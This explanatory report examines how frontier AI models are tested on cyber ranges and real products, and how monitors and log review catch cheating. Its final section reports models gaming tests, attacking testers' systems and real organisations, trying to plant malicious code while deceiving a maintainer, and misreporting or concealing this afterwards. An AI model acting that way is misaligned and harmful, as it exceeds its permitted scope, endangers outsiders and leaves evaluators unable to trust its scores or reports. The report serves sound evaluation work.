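AISI does not publish its ranges, so other researchers cannot repeat its tests. *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, by Liu, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026), provides eight ranges that anyone can run, the software for testing agents on them, and a separate set of tasks that involve attacking websites. Six security experts, each with more than five years' experience, helped to build the tests.

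Of the 156 machines in the eight ranges, 43 are on the intended attack routes and the other 113 are decoys or supporting services. Each range has between three and seven network segments, and the agent can usually cross from one to the next only through particular machines. At the start, the agent knows only the address of an entry point. It proves that it has taken over a machine by leaving a marker file there, rather than by retrieving a flag as is usual. Software checks for these files, so scoring is automatic and testers can count the machines the agent took over.

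Each attempt was limited to 500 steps and two hours. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, achieved an average success rate of 31.7% over three attempts. The other five models averaged between 5.7% and 15.0%. GPT-5.5's results varied considerably between attempts, and its score rises to 43.9% if a target counts as taken when any of the three succeeded. For example, it failed to take over one server with a ready-made tool in one attempt, but succeeded in another with a tool it wrote itself.

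The false leads and scattered clues that Ghanem had asked for caused many of the failures. Agents spent much of their effort on machines with no exploitable weakness, whereas an experienced tester would have picked out the promising ones. After taking over a machine, they also failed to search it for information about the rest of the network. In one range, no agent found the internal documents that would have led it to the next machine. A test on a flat network with no decoys would not have revealed either problem.

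Liu and colleagues repeated the tests with two levels of hints to help separate the possible causes of failure. A map of the network hardly helped GPT-5.5, whose average rose from 31.7% to 32.5%. When it also received details of the weaknesses, its average rose to 46.3%. Finding the weaknesses was therefore a large part of the difficulty, but GPT-5.5 still missed more than half of the targets even with these details. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 15.0% to 10.6% with the map and rose to 30.1% when the details were added. The map is unlikely to have made it worse, so the drop is probably due to chance variation across three attempts. Twelve of Claude Opus 4.7's attempts ended in refusals, which Liu and colleagues left out of the score.

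These ranges run in containers, the option AISI rejected, which makes them easy to copy and reset, as a public test needs to be. But they include no phishing, no attacks on cloud permissions and no attacks on Windows domains, the systems through which many companies manage their staff's accounts and computers. Liu and colleagues warn that their automatic checks may miss partial progress or a valid route that the builders did not foresee. Publishing the ranges also exposes them to solution contamination.

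### Adding a defender

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no active defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access. Irregular's results suggest that these omissions could matter a lot, because on its isolated challenges GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in simulated network attacks but only 52% in evading detection. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 94% and 51%, so the new model was better at attacking but barely better at staying hidden.

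Evaluators can add different levels of defence to a range. The lowest level is to record alerts without acting on them. Suppose an agent completes all 32 steps of an attack but sets off its third alert at step 9. An evaluator who assumes that a security team would step in at the third alert would credit the agent with 9 steps. This method takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but the score depends on the assumption about the security team. The agent also never has to deal with losing its access, and it has no reason to be discreet unless someone has told it to be.

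In a stronger version of this test, the network responds to the attack. Some of Liu and colleagues' ranges have antivirus software, decoy services that raise an alarm when touched, or an AI agent that watches for suspicious activity and reacts. Attacking agents could often adapt when the antivirus software removed their files, but they repeatedly triggered the decoys and left warnings in the logs. The defended ranges differ from the others in layout and difficulty, so comparing the two would not show how much the defences reduced the scores.

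Measuring a defender's effect requires running the same range with and without one, as *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) does. Most of the researchers work for the security company Alias Robotics or for CYBER RANGES, which supplies ranges to governments and armed forces, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. Claude Opus 4.6 played the attacker. The defender was another AI agent, run with either Opus 4.6 or a smaller model, alias2-mini. It could watch for intrusions, change settings and cut off connections. It knew the whole network and held the administrators' passwords, while the attacker started with only an entry point.

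In 60-minute sessions on an open-source platform, researchers compared three ways of placing the defenders. The table shows how many flags the attacker captured when Opus 4.6 was defending.

| Network | No defender | One defender on one machine | One defender on every machine | One defender controlling all machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 | 18 to 21 of 30, depending on the machine | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

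A defender on one machine achieved little, because the attacker went through similar machines nearby. Defenders that covered the whole network stopped it completely.

The scoring overstates the defenders' success. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues count every flag that the attacker did not capture as a success for the defence. In the larger network, the attacker captured 20 flags when there was no defender and never reached the other ten. It also captured 20 when they placed a defender on a database server away from its path. The paper records a defensive success of 33% for that second session, although the defender did not reduce the number of flags captured.

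The other, more serious problem is that the winning defenders in the larger network blocked connections so thoroughly that every server became unreachable. They were not penalised for this because the score counts only flags. A real company could not defend its website this way, because its customers need to reach it. A fair test would include simulated customers and staff, and would penalise a defender that stopped them from using the servers.

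The researchers then used two ranges supplied by CYBER RANGES, which were closer to real organisations' networks. The first was modelled on a technology company. With no defender, the attacker found 13 machines and took over 11 of them in just over four hours. With Opus 4.6 defending, the attacker took twelve hours to take over 6. It still gained control of the central system that manages accounts, because Opus 4.6 had overlooked one of its own monitoring systems. When alias2-mini defended the same network, it detected the attacker sooner but accidentally locked itself out, and the attacker again took over 11 machines.

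The second range represented a healthcare provider and a government agency. The attacker eventually took over both when nobody was defending, but took over no machines against either defender. These results are not directly comparable, because the undefended attacker had about 48 hours over several sessions, while the defended sessions lasted about seven hours and five hours. A fairer comparison is with the first undefended session, which lasted about four hours and in which the attacker took over only 3 of 15 machines.

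The session with alias2-mini is another reason for caution, because the attacker failed even though the defender mistakenly put its blocking rules on its own computer and watched the wrong part of the network. The attacker failed mainly because the passwords were strong and the existing security was good. According to the logs, Opus 4.6 detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later, but the attacker might have failed even without that.

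According to the paper's summary, defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%. That range leaves out the single-machine defences, under which the attacker still captured 60–70% of the flags, and the failure of alias2-mini at the technology company. The results support the narrower conclusion that the same attacking model can take over most of a network or get nothing, depending on who is defending and where. A score from an undefended range is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do against a competent security team.

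The results may also exaggerate what defenders can do. The attacker had instructions to be stealthy but was noisy in practice, which made it easy to detect. A human criminal using the same model might make it quieter. In the two ranges from CYBER RANGES, the defender also had a 30-minute head start, and few companies get that much warning of an attack.

### What defended ranges cost

The AI defender can be cheap to run. In the network of 30 machines, one Opus 4.6 agent controlling every machine cost $1.31 for the session, while 30 separate agents cost $63. The larger burden is the time needed to build a range with working monitoring systems and run it. A defended session at the technology company took up to twelve hours, so 40 sessions in sequence could take 20 days.

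Longer sessions also give the equipment more chances to fail. On a commercial training range with 15 machines and no defenders, eight of the ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 ended early because connections dropped or tools stopped responding. Counting these as ordinary failures would have measured the reliability of the network connection. Companies can also shut down their ranges. Hack The Box, the company behind this one, closed another service on which researchers had pitted attackers against defenders, so nobody can repeat those tests.

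An AI defender also adds randomness. Suppose it sets up its defences well in half of all sessions and makes a mistake in the other half, and the attacker succeeds 10% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second. The attacker's true average is 40%, but testers who let the defender prepare once and then run ten attacks will report a rate near 10% or near 70%, depending on how that preparation went. They have to repeat the defender's preparation as well as the attack. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues agree that defenders vary too much for single sessions to be enough, although they ran only one session for each defender on each of the two CYBER RANGES networks.

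Tests are easier to repeat when the defender follows fixed rules, because the designer can specify exactly which actions raise an alarm and how likely the defender is to notice them. But *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* warns that training environments built this way give little exposure to attacks their designers did not foresee, or to the messiness of real operations. In a test, an attacker could do well by learning the rules of one artificial defender.

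Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues see a long-term advantage in AI defenders. Attackers and defenders can both use the latest models, so a range should stay difficult as models improve, without being redesigned. This would delay saturation, but the score would then measure attackers relative to current defenders. If next year's model attacks twice as well and the defender also improves, the score may not change, even though the model is much more dangerous to companies that still have this year's defences. To track attackers' capability over time, evaluators would need to keep the defender fixed. They could use an open-weight model, which no company can withdraw, and report results against an up-to-date defender separately.

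AISI announced in April 2026 that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response to attacks. Its newest range, Zero Energy, is harder for another reason. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), its builders did not intentionally plant a route.

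## Test environments without a planted route

When experts plant a route in a cyber range, they know that a solution exists, which steps it takes and roughly how long a person would need. Without a planted route, they know none of this before the first test, but they can see whether a model finds a way in that nobody prepared, as an attacker on a real company usually has to.

### What a success or a failure shows

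If a model succeeds in a range without a planted route, it has found weaknesses that the builders overlooked. It cannot have memorised the solution, because nobody had worked one out, but its training data may describe flaws in the ordinary software that the builders installed.

Failures are less informative in a range without a planted route, because there may be no route that anyone could find. Suppose a strong model finds 80% of the routes that exist and a weak one finds 10%. In a range with a planted route, the weak model fails 90% of the time and the strong one 20%, so a failure is 4.5 times as likely with the weak model. If there is only an even chance that the range has a route, the weak model fails 95% of the time and the strong one 60%. A failure is then only 1.6 times as likely with the weak model, which makes it much weaker evidence of which model the testers have. Successes are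 as informative as before, because the strong model still succeeds eight times as often as the weak one.

The builders also can't tell how difficult the range is. Strengthening one server doesn't make the range harder if an easier way in remains open on another, and they don't know where the easiest way in is. Human testers could provide a rough benchmark. If three experienced people attacked the range for a month and found nothing, a model that got in would have outperformed them. But if the model failed too, the builders still wouldn't know whether a route existed.

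Once one model succeeds, testers know the range has a route, and they can interpret another model's failure there much as they would if somebody had planted the route.

### How AISI built and tested Zero Energy

AISI built a series of harder ranges after Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April 2026. The hardest of them, Zero Energy, simulates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) presents the results. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, helped review its design. The network has separate sections for corporate work, management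 and research. Its defences include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that protects individual machines automatically.

Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research section. AISI gave it no guidance beyond this objective and no internet access.

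AISI tested three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra, its predecessor, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. An infrastructure fault ended a twelfth run early. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed in every run.

Many headlines used GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also objects to reports that the model did in five hours what took people five months. People spent the five months building the network, so the comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

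The models' methods are at least as important as their success rates. AISI says both Astra models carried out original security research. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, combined findings from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, where a model could make substantial progress by recognising familiar weaknesses.

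### What the runs establish

Twelve successes out of twelve are consistent with a true success rate as low as 74%, which is still high. All 23 successes come from one network, which is a more serious limitation. Testing on a second and third network would help much more than further runs on this one.

AISI describes Zero Energy as significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't say by how much. The two results therefore show that models improved between April and November, but not how fast. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Builders have little basis for such a forecast if they don't know where the easiest route is.

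Success rates on Zero Energy no longer distinguish the two Astra models, but time and cost still do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 64% lower than GPT-6 Astra's, and its median cost was 61% lower. These measures are less stable than success rates because cost depends on token prices and time depends partly on how fast the computers run the model.

The Astra runs proved that a route existed, which makes GPT-5.6 Sol's failure easier to interpret. But AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. The comparison shows that the Astra models were much better under these conditions, but it does not rule out that a more patient attacker could get in using Sol.

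At $168, a successful run cost about a third of the $500 that made attacks on dental practices profitable in the earlier example. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* concludes that price is unlikely to stop a motivated attacker. That is probably true of the token price, but the $168 doesn't cover getting around OpenAI's safeguards, reaching the network or avoiding being caught, all of which an attacker would also have to do.

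### How the test differed from a real attack

The conditions of the test did not all make it easier than an attack on a real company.

| Condition in Zero Energy | Compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off | Easier than using the public service |
| No security team watching or responding | Easier |
| Some Windows protections switched off | Easier than against a network that uses them |
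| Software updates from before September 2026 | Easier than against a fully updated network |
| More access at the start than AISI intended | Easier than starting outside |
| Administrative control as the only goal | Easier than also stealing data and keeping access |
| No internet access | Harder |
| No human help | Harder |
| Small network without cloud systems or real users | Could be either |

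The extra access came from a mistake in setting up the range. The models still had no login details, but they could reach internal systems as an attacker with a foothold could. Mistakes are a particular problem in a range without a planted route, because its purpose is to see whether a model finds weaknesses that nobody intended. Finding a weakness that a real company might have is a fair success, but a weakness that exists only because of how the testers run their simulation is a fault in the test.

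The mistake makes it impossible to say whether the models could have broken in from outside. It matters less for a comparison with AISI's first two ranges, where the attacker started inside the network by design. The next version of Zero Energy will test models separately from outside the network and from a foothold inside it, so AISI should be able to tell which part of the attack a model can do.

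The lack of a security team is probably the largest difference. The range had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI agent investigated alerts or shut the attacker out. The median run lasted 15.4 hours, which would give a competent team a good deal of time to react. The NCSC thinks such attacks would probably be detectable, but that helps only organisations that monitor for them.

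AISI switched off the Windows protections because they worked badly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. The network's designers may well have wanted them on. Problems like this can make a simulated network less secure than its design, and they are hard to avoid entirely when testers need many identical copies.

The small size of the network could have helped or hindered the models. A company with cloud services, thousands of employees and forgotten old machines gives an attacker more ways in, but also more to search. AISI notes that most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage identities, so a network run entirely on a company's own premises is unusual. The result is therefore better evidence of the models' ability to do security research than of their success rate against typical companies.

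Safeguards would also affect what users of the public service could do. OpenAI reports that, in its tests, GPT-6.2 Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to talk it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also said it had released Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested. But a refusal rate for single requests doesn't show how many attackers could complete a long operation, since some would rephrase their requests and OpenAI would detect and ban others.

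Testing without safeguards is still useful, because some people will never face them. A thief who stole a copy of the model could run it without OpenAI's monitoring, and anyone can remove the restrictions from an open-weight model. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable cyber capability during 2027, because AISI's work suggests that they trail the best closed models by four to six months. At least some of the evidence for this lag comes from isolated tasks, so the same lag may not hold for the original research that Zero Energy seems to require.

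### Whether the result supports a "Critical" rating

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a policy for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards, and "Critical" is its highest level. Under the framework, a model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

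AISI says its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models, particularly because they show the models can devise and carry out a whole attack. The evidence is strongest on novelty, because nobody had prepared a route and the models did their own research. They also worked without guidance, although "gain administrative control of the research section" is a more specific goal than "steal this company's research".

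The evidence that the models can carry out an attack from start to finish is weaker. They began with access they should not have had, and the test ended when they gained control, before they had to steal anything or remain in the network. OpenAI's definition also refers to hardened "targets", and Zero Energy is one target. It was well designed, but some of its protections were off and its updates were more than two months old when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November.

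The interpretation of these results depends largely on what "hardened" means. Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra and concluded that its capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", but AISI found that the same model broke into a hardened network in every completed run. Both findings can be correct, because the two organisations tested different targets and may have set different standards for hardening. OpenAI's definition doesn't make clear which standard applies.

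OpenAI had classified GPT-6 Astra before AISI's Zero Energy result. In August 2026, before the model's release, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the "Critical" level. It later announced that Astra met the threshold and required stronger safeguards during development and before release, as OODA Loop reported. AISI's result is therefore a check on OpenAI's decision, which is valuable because the company otherwise judges its own model, partly with tests it has chosen itself.

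For a company that strengthens its safeguards whenever it can't rule out a dangerous capability, a model's success on an imperfect, somewhat easy range is enough reason to act. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure, by contrast, is consistent with OpenAI's decision to place it one level lower, at "High", but would not have justified that decision.

AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This is true of the models' capability under the test conditions, since a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering them might improve their results. But an attacker would not necessarily do as well against a real company, because so many of the conditions made the test easier.

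The NCSC says that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but that it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks, especially those that don't meet national security standards. This inference is reasonable, because a model that can break into a well-built network should often manage a badly built one, but AISI did not test it. Attackers also may not need original research to break into badly built networks. In November the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses exploited in a recent wave of AI-assisted attacks were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

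### FrontierCyber's real targets

Evaluators can give a model real products to attack instead of simulating a company. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* introduced such a benchmark in June 2026. Its targets include physical phones and routers, databases, hosted services and widely used software, all under Irregular's control, and nobody has planted a flaw in any of them. Irregular sells evaluations, so it benefits if AI companies believe older tests are no longer enough. The evidence of saturation from AISI and others suggests this belief is largely correct.

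Each challenge has three parts, which are the same for every model:

- The environment is the product under attack, including its version and settings. Even installing an extra app can create or remove a route.
- The objective is a result that software can verify, such as reading a protected file. The model proves success by recovering a flag.
- The configuration sets the model's starting access, tools, information and budget.

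The model can choose its own route. Some challenges require it to find a new flaw, while others use an older version of a product with a publicly known flaw and test whether the model can turn that flaw into a working attack. Irregular marks the known-flaw challenges separately, because a model might be good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them, or the reverse.

When the difficulty of a challenge is unknown, Irregular estimates it in advance. It considers how complex and readable the code is, how closely other researchers have examined it, how often they have found flaws in it, how strong its defences are and how many steps an attack would probably take. It then rates each challenge Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. After the models have run, Irregular compares its predictions with the full and partial solutions the models found and recalibrates the difficulty.

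Partial solutions are valuable because a model may discover a serious flaw without reaching the objective. To detect this, Irregular places markers in the environment. For example, it can install an app with a unique name on a phone and ask a model to attack through a web browser, which should not be able to see which other apps are installed. If the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past one of the phone's protections. Experts review cases that software can't grade, with help from an AI agent that Irregular calibrates against the experts' grades.

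This makes some failures easier to interpret. A model that found two flaws but could not combine them is closer to success than one that found nothing. But if a model leaves no markers, the testers still don't know whether the target was secure or the model missed a flaw.

### What the first scores suggest about difficulty

In June, Irregular reported that models had found previously unknown flaws in several products, but it gave no scores and promised a more detailed report. Its later assessment of GPT-6 Astra, carried out with OpenAI, gives success rates for two models on 226 challenges.

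| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

The overall improvement is large, but the difficulty ratings seem to predict the results poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Chance could explain these small reversals. Irregular may also have misjudged how hard some products were, or the Medium group may contain more targets with no route that a current model could find. If only half of the Medium targets had such a route, GPT-6 Astra's 30% would mean that it found a route in 60% of the targets that had one.

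The zeros for Elite challenges are also based on few cases. If the percentages are simple shares of challenges solved, GPT-5.6 Sol solved at most 17.5% of any group, so its 34 solutions came from at least 195 challenges outside the Elite group. That leaves at most 31 Elite challenges. Two models' failures on so few targets, some of which may have no route, don't establish a firm limit on what models can do.

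The 86 successes are also not a count of new flaws, because the total includes any challenges that used known ones. Some targets were weaker than the products people use, which made those tests less realistic. In one case, GPT-6 Astra found a new flaw in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off one of the browser's protections. An attacker would have needed another flaw to take over an ordinary copy.

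### Realism and comparability

AISI can restore Zero Energy to the same state before every run, so it can compare models tested months apart. The comparison is fair only if later models haven't learned how earlier ones got in, and AISI has published a technical report that may end up in the later models' training data. The network will also become less realistic as real companies update their systems.

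FrontierCyber has the opposite problem, because its targets change. Manufacturers update their products, and Irregular reports any new flaw a model finds so that the manufacturer can repair it. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 challenges in June, and manufacturers then repair the flaws behind 20 of them. If Irregular updates the products and tests a better model in September, that model might solve the remaining 10 and 18 others. It would score 28 and look worse than the June model, which might now solve only 10.

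Irregular therefore uses dated snapshots, which record the challenges, software versions, settings and scoring rules. The difficulty can still change while the software stays the same, because a flaw that nobody knew about in June may be public by September. Irregular's rule is to compare models only on the same snapshot and at the same time. To measure progress, testers have to rerun an old model alongside each new one, which costs more and is possible only while the old model remains available.

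Running the same model on two successive snapshots could connect their results. GPT-6 Astra's odds of solving a FrontierCyber challenge were about 3.5 times GPT-5.6 Sol's (86 successes to 140 failures, against 34 to 192). If Astra's successor had twice Astra's odds on a later snapshot, that would suggest about seven times Sol's odds, without running Sol again. This works only if the odds ratio between two models is about the same on different sets of targets, and the errors add up with each new snapshot.

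## When the model under test breaks the rules

A model can reach the flag through a forbidden shortcut instead of doing the task. Its score then overstates its ability, which makes comparisons with other models unreliable. The model can also act on systems outside the test, which may harm people who never agreed to take part.

These failures can occur separately. A model that copies a puzzle's solution from a blog spoils its score but hurts nobody. A model that attacks a real company by mistake and then fails its task gets an accurate score of zero, so testers who looked only at scores would miss the attack.

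### How often models cheat

In July 2026 AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of its own cyber tests. The study defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope, or against its explicit rules, that a model takes to reach its goal in a way the task was not meant to allow. The label doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone, so a model that misunderstood the rules can still count as cheating.

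AISI studied five models and did not prompt any of them to cheat. A separate language model, acting as a monitor, read the record of each run and marked any cheating. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how many cases it missed by testing it on cheating that people had found. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the results.

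| Model | Runs in which it tried to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's figure comes from 67 of 475 runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 17%. If the other models had a similar number of runs, chance could explain the differences between the three OpenAI models, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. Even that gap is less certain than this calculation implies, because one badly worded rule could produce many cases of cheating in repeated runs of the same task. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks how a company trains a model matters a good deal.

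AISI calls these rates lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. They are lower bounds only if false alarms are rarer than misses. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs, and the monitor catches 80 of those but wrongly flags 45 (5%) of the other 900. It will report 125 cases, or 12.5%, when the true rate is 10%.

The rates count attempts, so they don't show how much cheating inflated any score. AISI's staff also read transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and to their knowledge, none of their published results includes undetected cheating. However, AISI says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

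The models commonly searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, or probed the testing software for the answer. In one case, AISI had made a setup error that made the task impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to get into AISI's own testing systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI thinks it might have succeeded against less secure systems.

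AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models did not consistently admit it, and in less than half of cases they described what they had done as wrong. Often they described the action accurately but said the rules allowed it, which may have been an honest misunderstanding.

The models' written reasoning was not much more helpful. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because the model controls how much reasoning it writes. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases. In other runs, models wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it. Evaluators therefore need to check a model's actions regardless of its written reasoning.

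### When an unintended solution is evidence of skill

Real attackers don't follow rules, so it may seem odd to penalise a model for breaking them. In a range without a planted route, every solution is unintended, and the model's task is to find one. Even if there is a planted route, a model that finds another way through the simulated company has shown the skill the test is meant to measure.

A useful question is whether an attacker would have the same opportunity against a real target. Attackers can look up published flaws in a company's software, so a model that does this is showing a relevant skill. But no website gives the steps for breaking into a particular company's network, so a model that copies a contest solution has used something that exists only because the task is a test. So has a model that reads the flag from the testers' scoring program.

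Attacks on the testers' systems are harder to classify because they invalidate the score but may show more skill than the task required. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cyber evaluation. The Decoder describes this as an attempt to get a benchmark's solution. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored. The models' successful break-in at a real company should not raise their benchmark score, but anyone assessing the risk they pose would need to know about it.

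Testers also have to decide how to score runs in which the model cheated. Suppose a model succeeds in 50 of 100 runs but cheated in 12 of those 50. If the testers count the 12 as failures, the score is 38%. If they leave them out, it is 38 of 88, or 43%. Counting them as failures assumes that the model would have failed those runs without cheating. Leaving them out assumes that it would have succeeded about as often as in its other runs, which is doubtful if models cheat mostly when they are stuck. The best solution is to remove the shortcut and run the task again.

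### The argument for reading the logs

Testers can tell these cases apart only by looking at what happened during a run. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody should rely on an agent's score without examining the logs. A log records the agent's instructions, each action and its result, any written reasoning, and how the testers graded the outcome.

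They argue that a pass or fail alone does not show that a score is internally and externally valid or that the agent will behave safely. An agent may do something dangerous on the way to a pass.

Logs can reveal faults that lower scores as well as cheating that raises them. Kirgis and colleagues describe how researchers at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, raised performance on a cyber test by 10% just by installing software packages that the standard setup lacked. In another case, a scoring fault led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.

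Their own case study is a customer service test, the airline section of a benchmark called τ-Bench. An agent has to help a simulated customer while following the airline's written policy. Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs of 13 agents and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks:

- In nine, the official answer broke the airline's policy.
- In eight, the instructions were ambiguous.
- In eight, the database or the grading was wrong.

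The benchmark's score estimates how often an agent would succeed in all five attempts at a task. When Kirgis and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Such a large rise was almost inevitable. The two halves of the benchmark are equal in size, so the faulty tasks must have averaged just 1.6%, and removing half the tasks nearly doubles the average when nearly every agent fails them. Kirgis and colleagues also began their search with tasks that had very low success rates, so they were more likely to find faults that lowered scores than faults that raised them. The faults still matter, because an agent can hardly pass a task whose official answer is wrong.

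Reviewers don't always agree on what counts as a fault. A team at Amazon had separately found problems in 24 of the tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues also rejected 20 of those. When they had GPT-5 look for faults, it flagged 35 tasks, and their manual review confirmed 23.

Kirgis and colleagues answer several objections. One is that testers should simply build better tests. They agree in principle, but think nobody can foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. Another is that "a win is a win", since an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has still succeeded. They reply that a test is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, so testers need to know whether the agent would still succeed if the environment changed slightly. This is a good reply when the agent copied a flag, but a weaker one when it broke into the testing system, because that skill might well work elsewhere.

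The remaining objection is that people cannot read all the logs, so they have to use language models, which make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues answer that recognising a particular behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out a long task. Some of them work for organisations that make tools for reading logs, so they stand to benefit from the practice, but AISI's results on cheating support their argument.

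### What it costs

Kirgis and colleagues concede that good log analysis takes time and money, and think this is one reason it isn't standard practice. They consider it cheaper than running more tests, because an agent has to reprocess its growing log at every step, while a model that checks the log needs to read it only a few times.

Human time is probably a tighter limit than money. Suppose a tester has 500 logs of a million tokens each, and a model costs $3 per million tokens read. Having the model read every log once costs $1,500. If an expert needs an hour per log, reading all 500 takes more than 12 working weeks. Reading only 60 logs that the model flagged and 40 that it didn't, to check for missed cases, still takes two and a half weeks, which is too slow for many tests before a release. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours for at least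 thousands of simulations.

AISI has released an open-source tool, Transect, that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide which parts to examine closely. Such tools work best when the behaviour they look for is fairly common. For example, if a monitor catches 95% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, about 93% of its flags will be correct when 12% of runs involve cheating. When only one run in 10,000 involves an attack on an outsider, about 99% of its flags will be false alarms.

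### Attacks on real organisations and people

Attacks on outsiders were similarly rare in Irregular's tests. In one scenario, a model had to help a dishonest employee get into a company's database. Irregular invented a name for the company without noticing that it matched a real internet domain. The environment was also connected to the internet by mistake. The instructions gave the simulated target's location, and most models stayed there, but a few attacked the real domain instead and got into a database.

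Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At a rate of exactly one in 10,000, a company that ran 5,000 simulations would have a 39% chance of at least one incident. Irregular says its monitoring did not catch the incidents sooner because ordinary security tools flag hacking, and nearly everything the model does in these tests is hacking.

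Anthropic found four incidents involving Claude in cyber tests built by one outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the internet. These incidents may overlap with those that Irregular described, so adding the two accounts together could count some incidents twice. To look for others, Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. Anthropic found no other cases as serious.

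AISI's incident was different because AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted cyber ranges in July 2026. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

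Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents found and used things that an earlier one had left online. Because the runs were not independent, 21% is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 does this. This also undermines the scores, since the usual margins of error assume that one run cannot help another.

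AISI attributes the behaviour partly to the agents' persistence and the difficulty of the task. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task appear impossible to complete within its limits, but agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid using the internet in this way, as it had thought this unnecessary for models trained to behave well.

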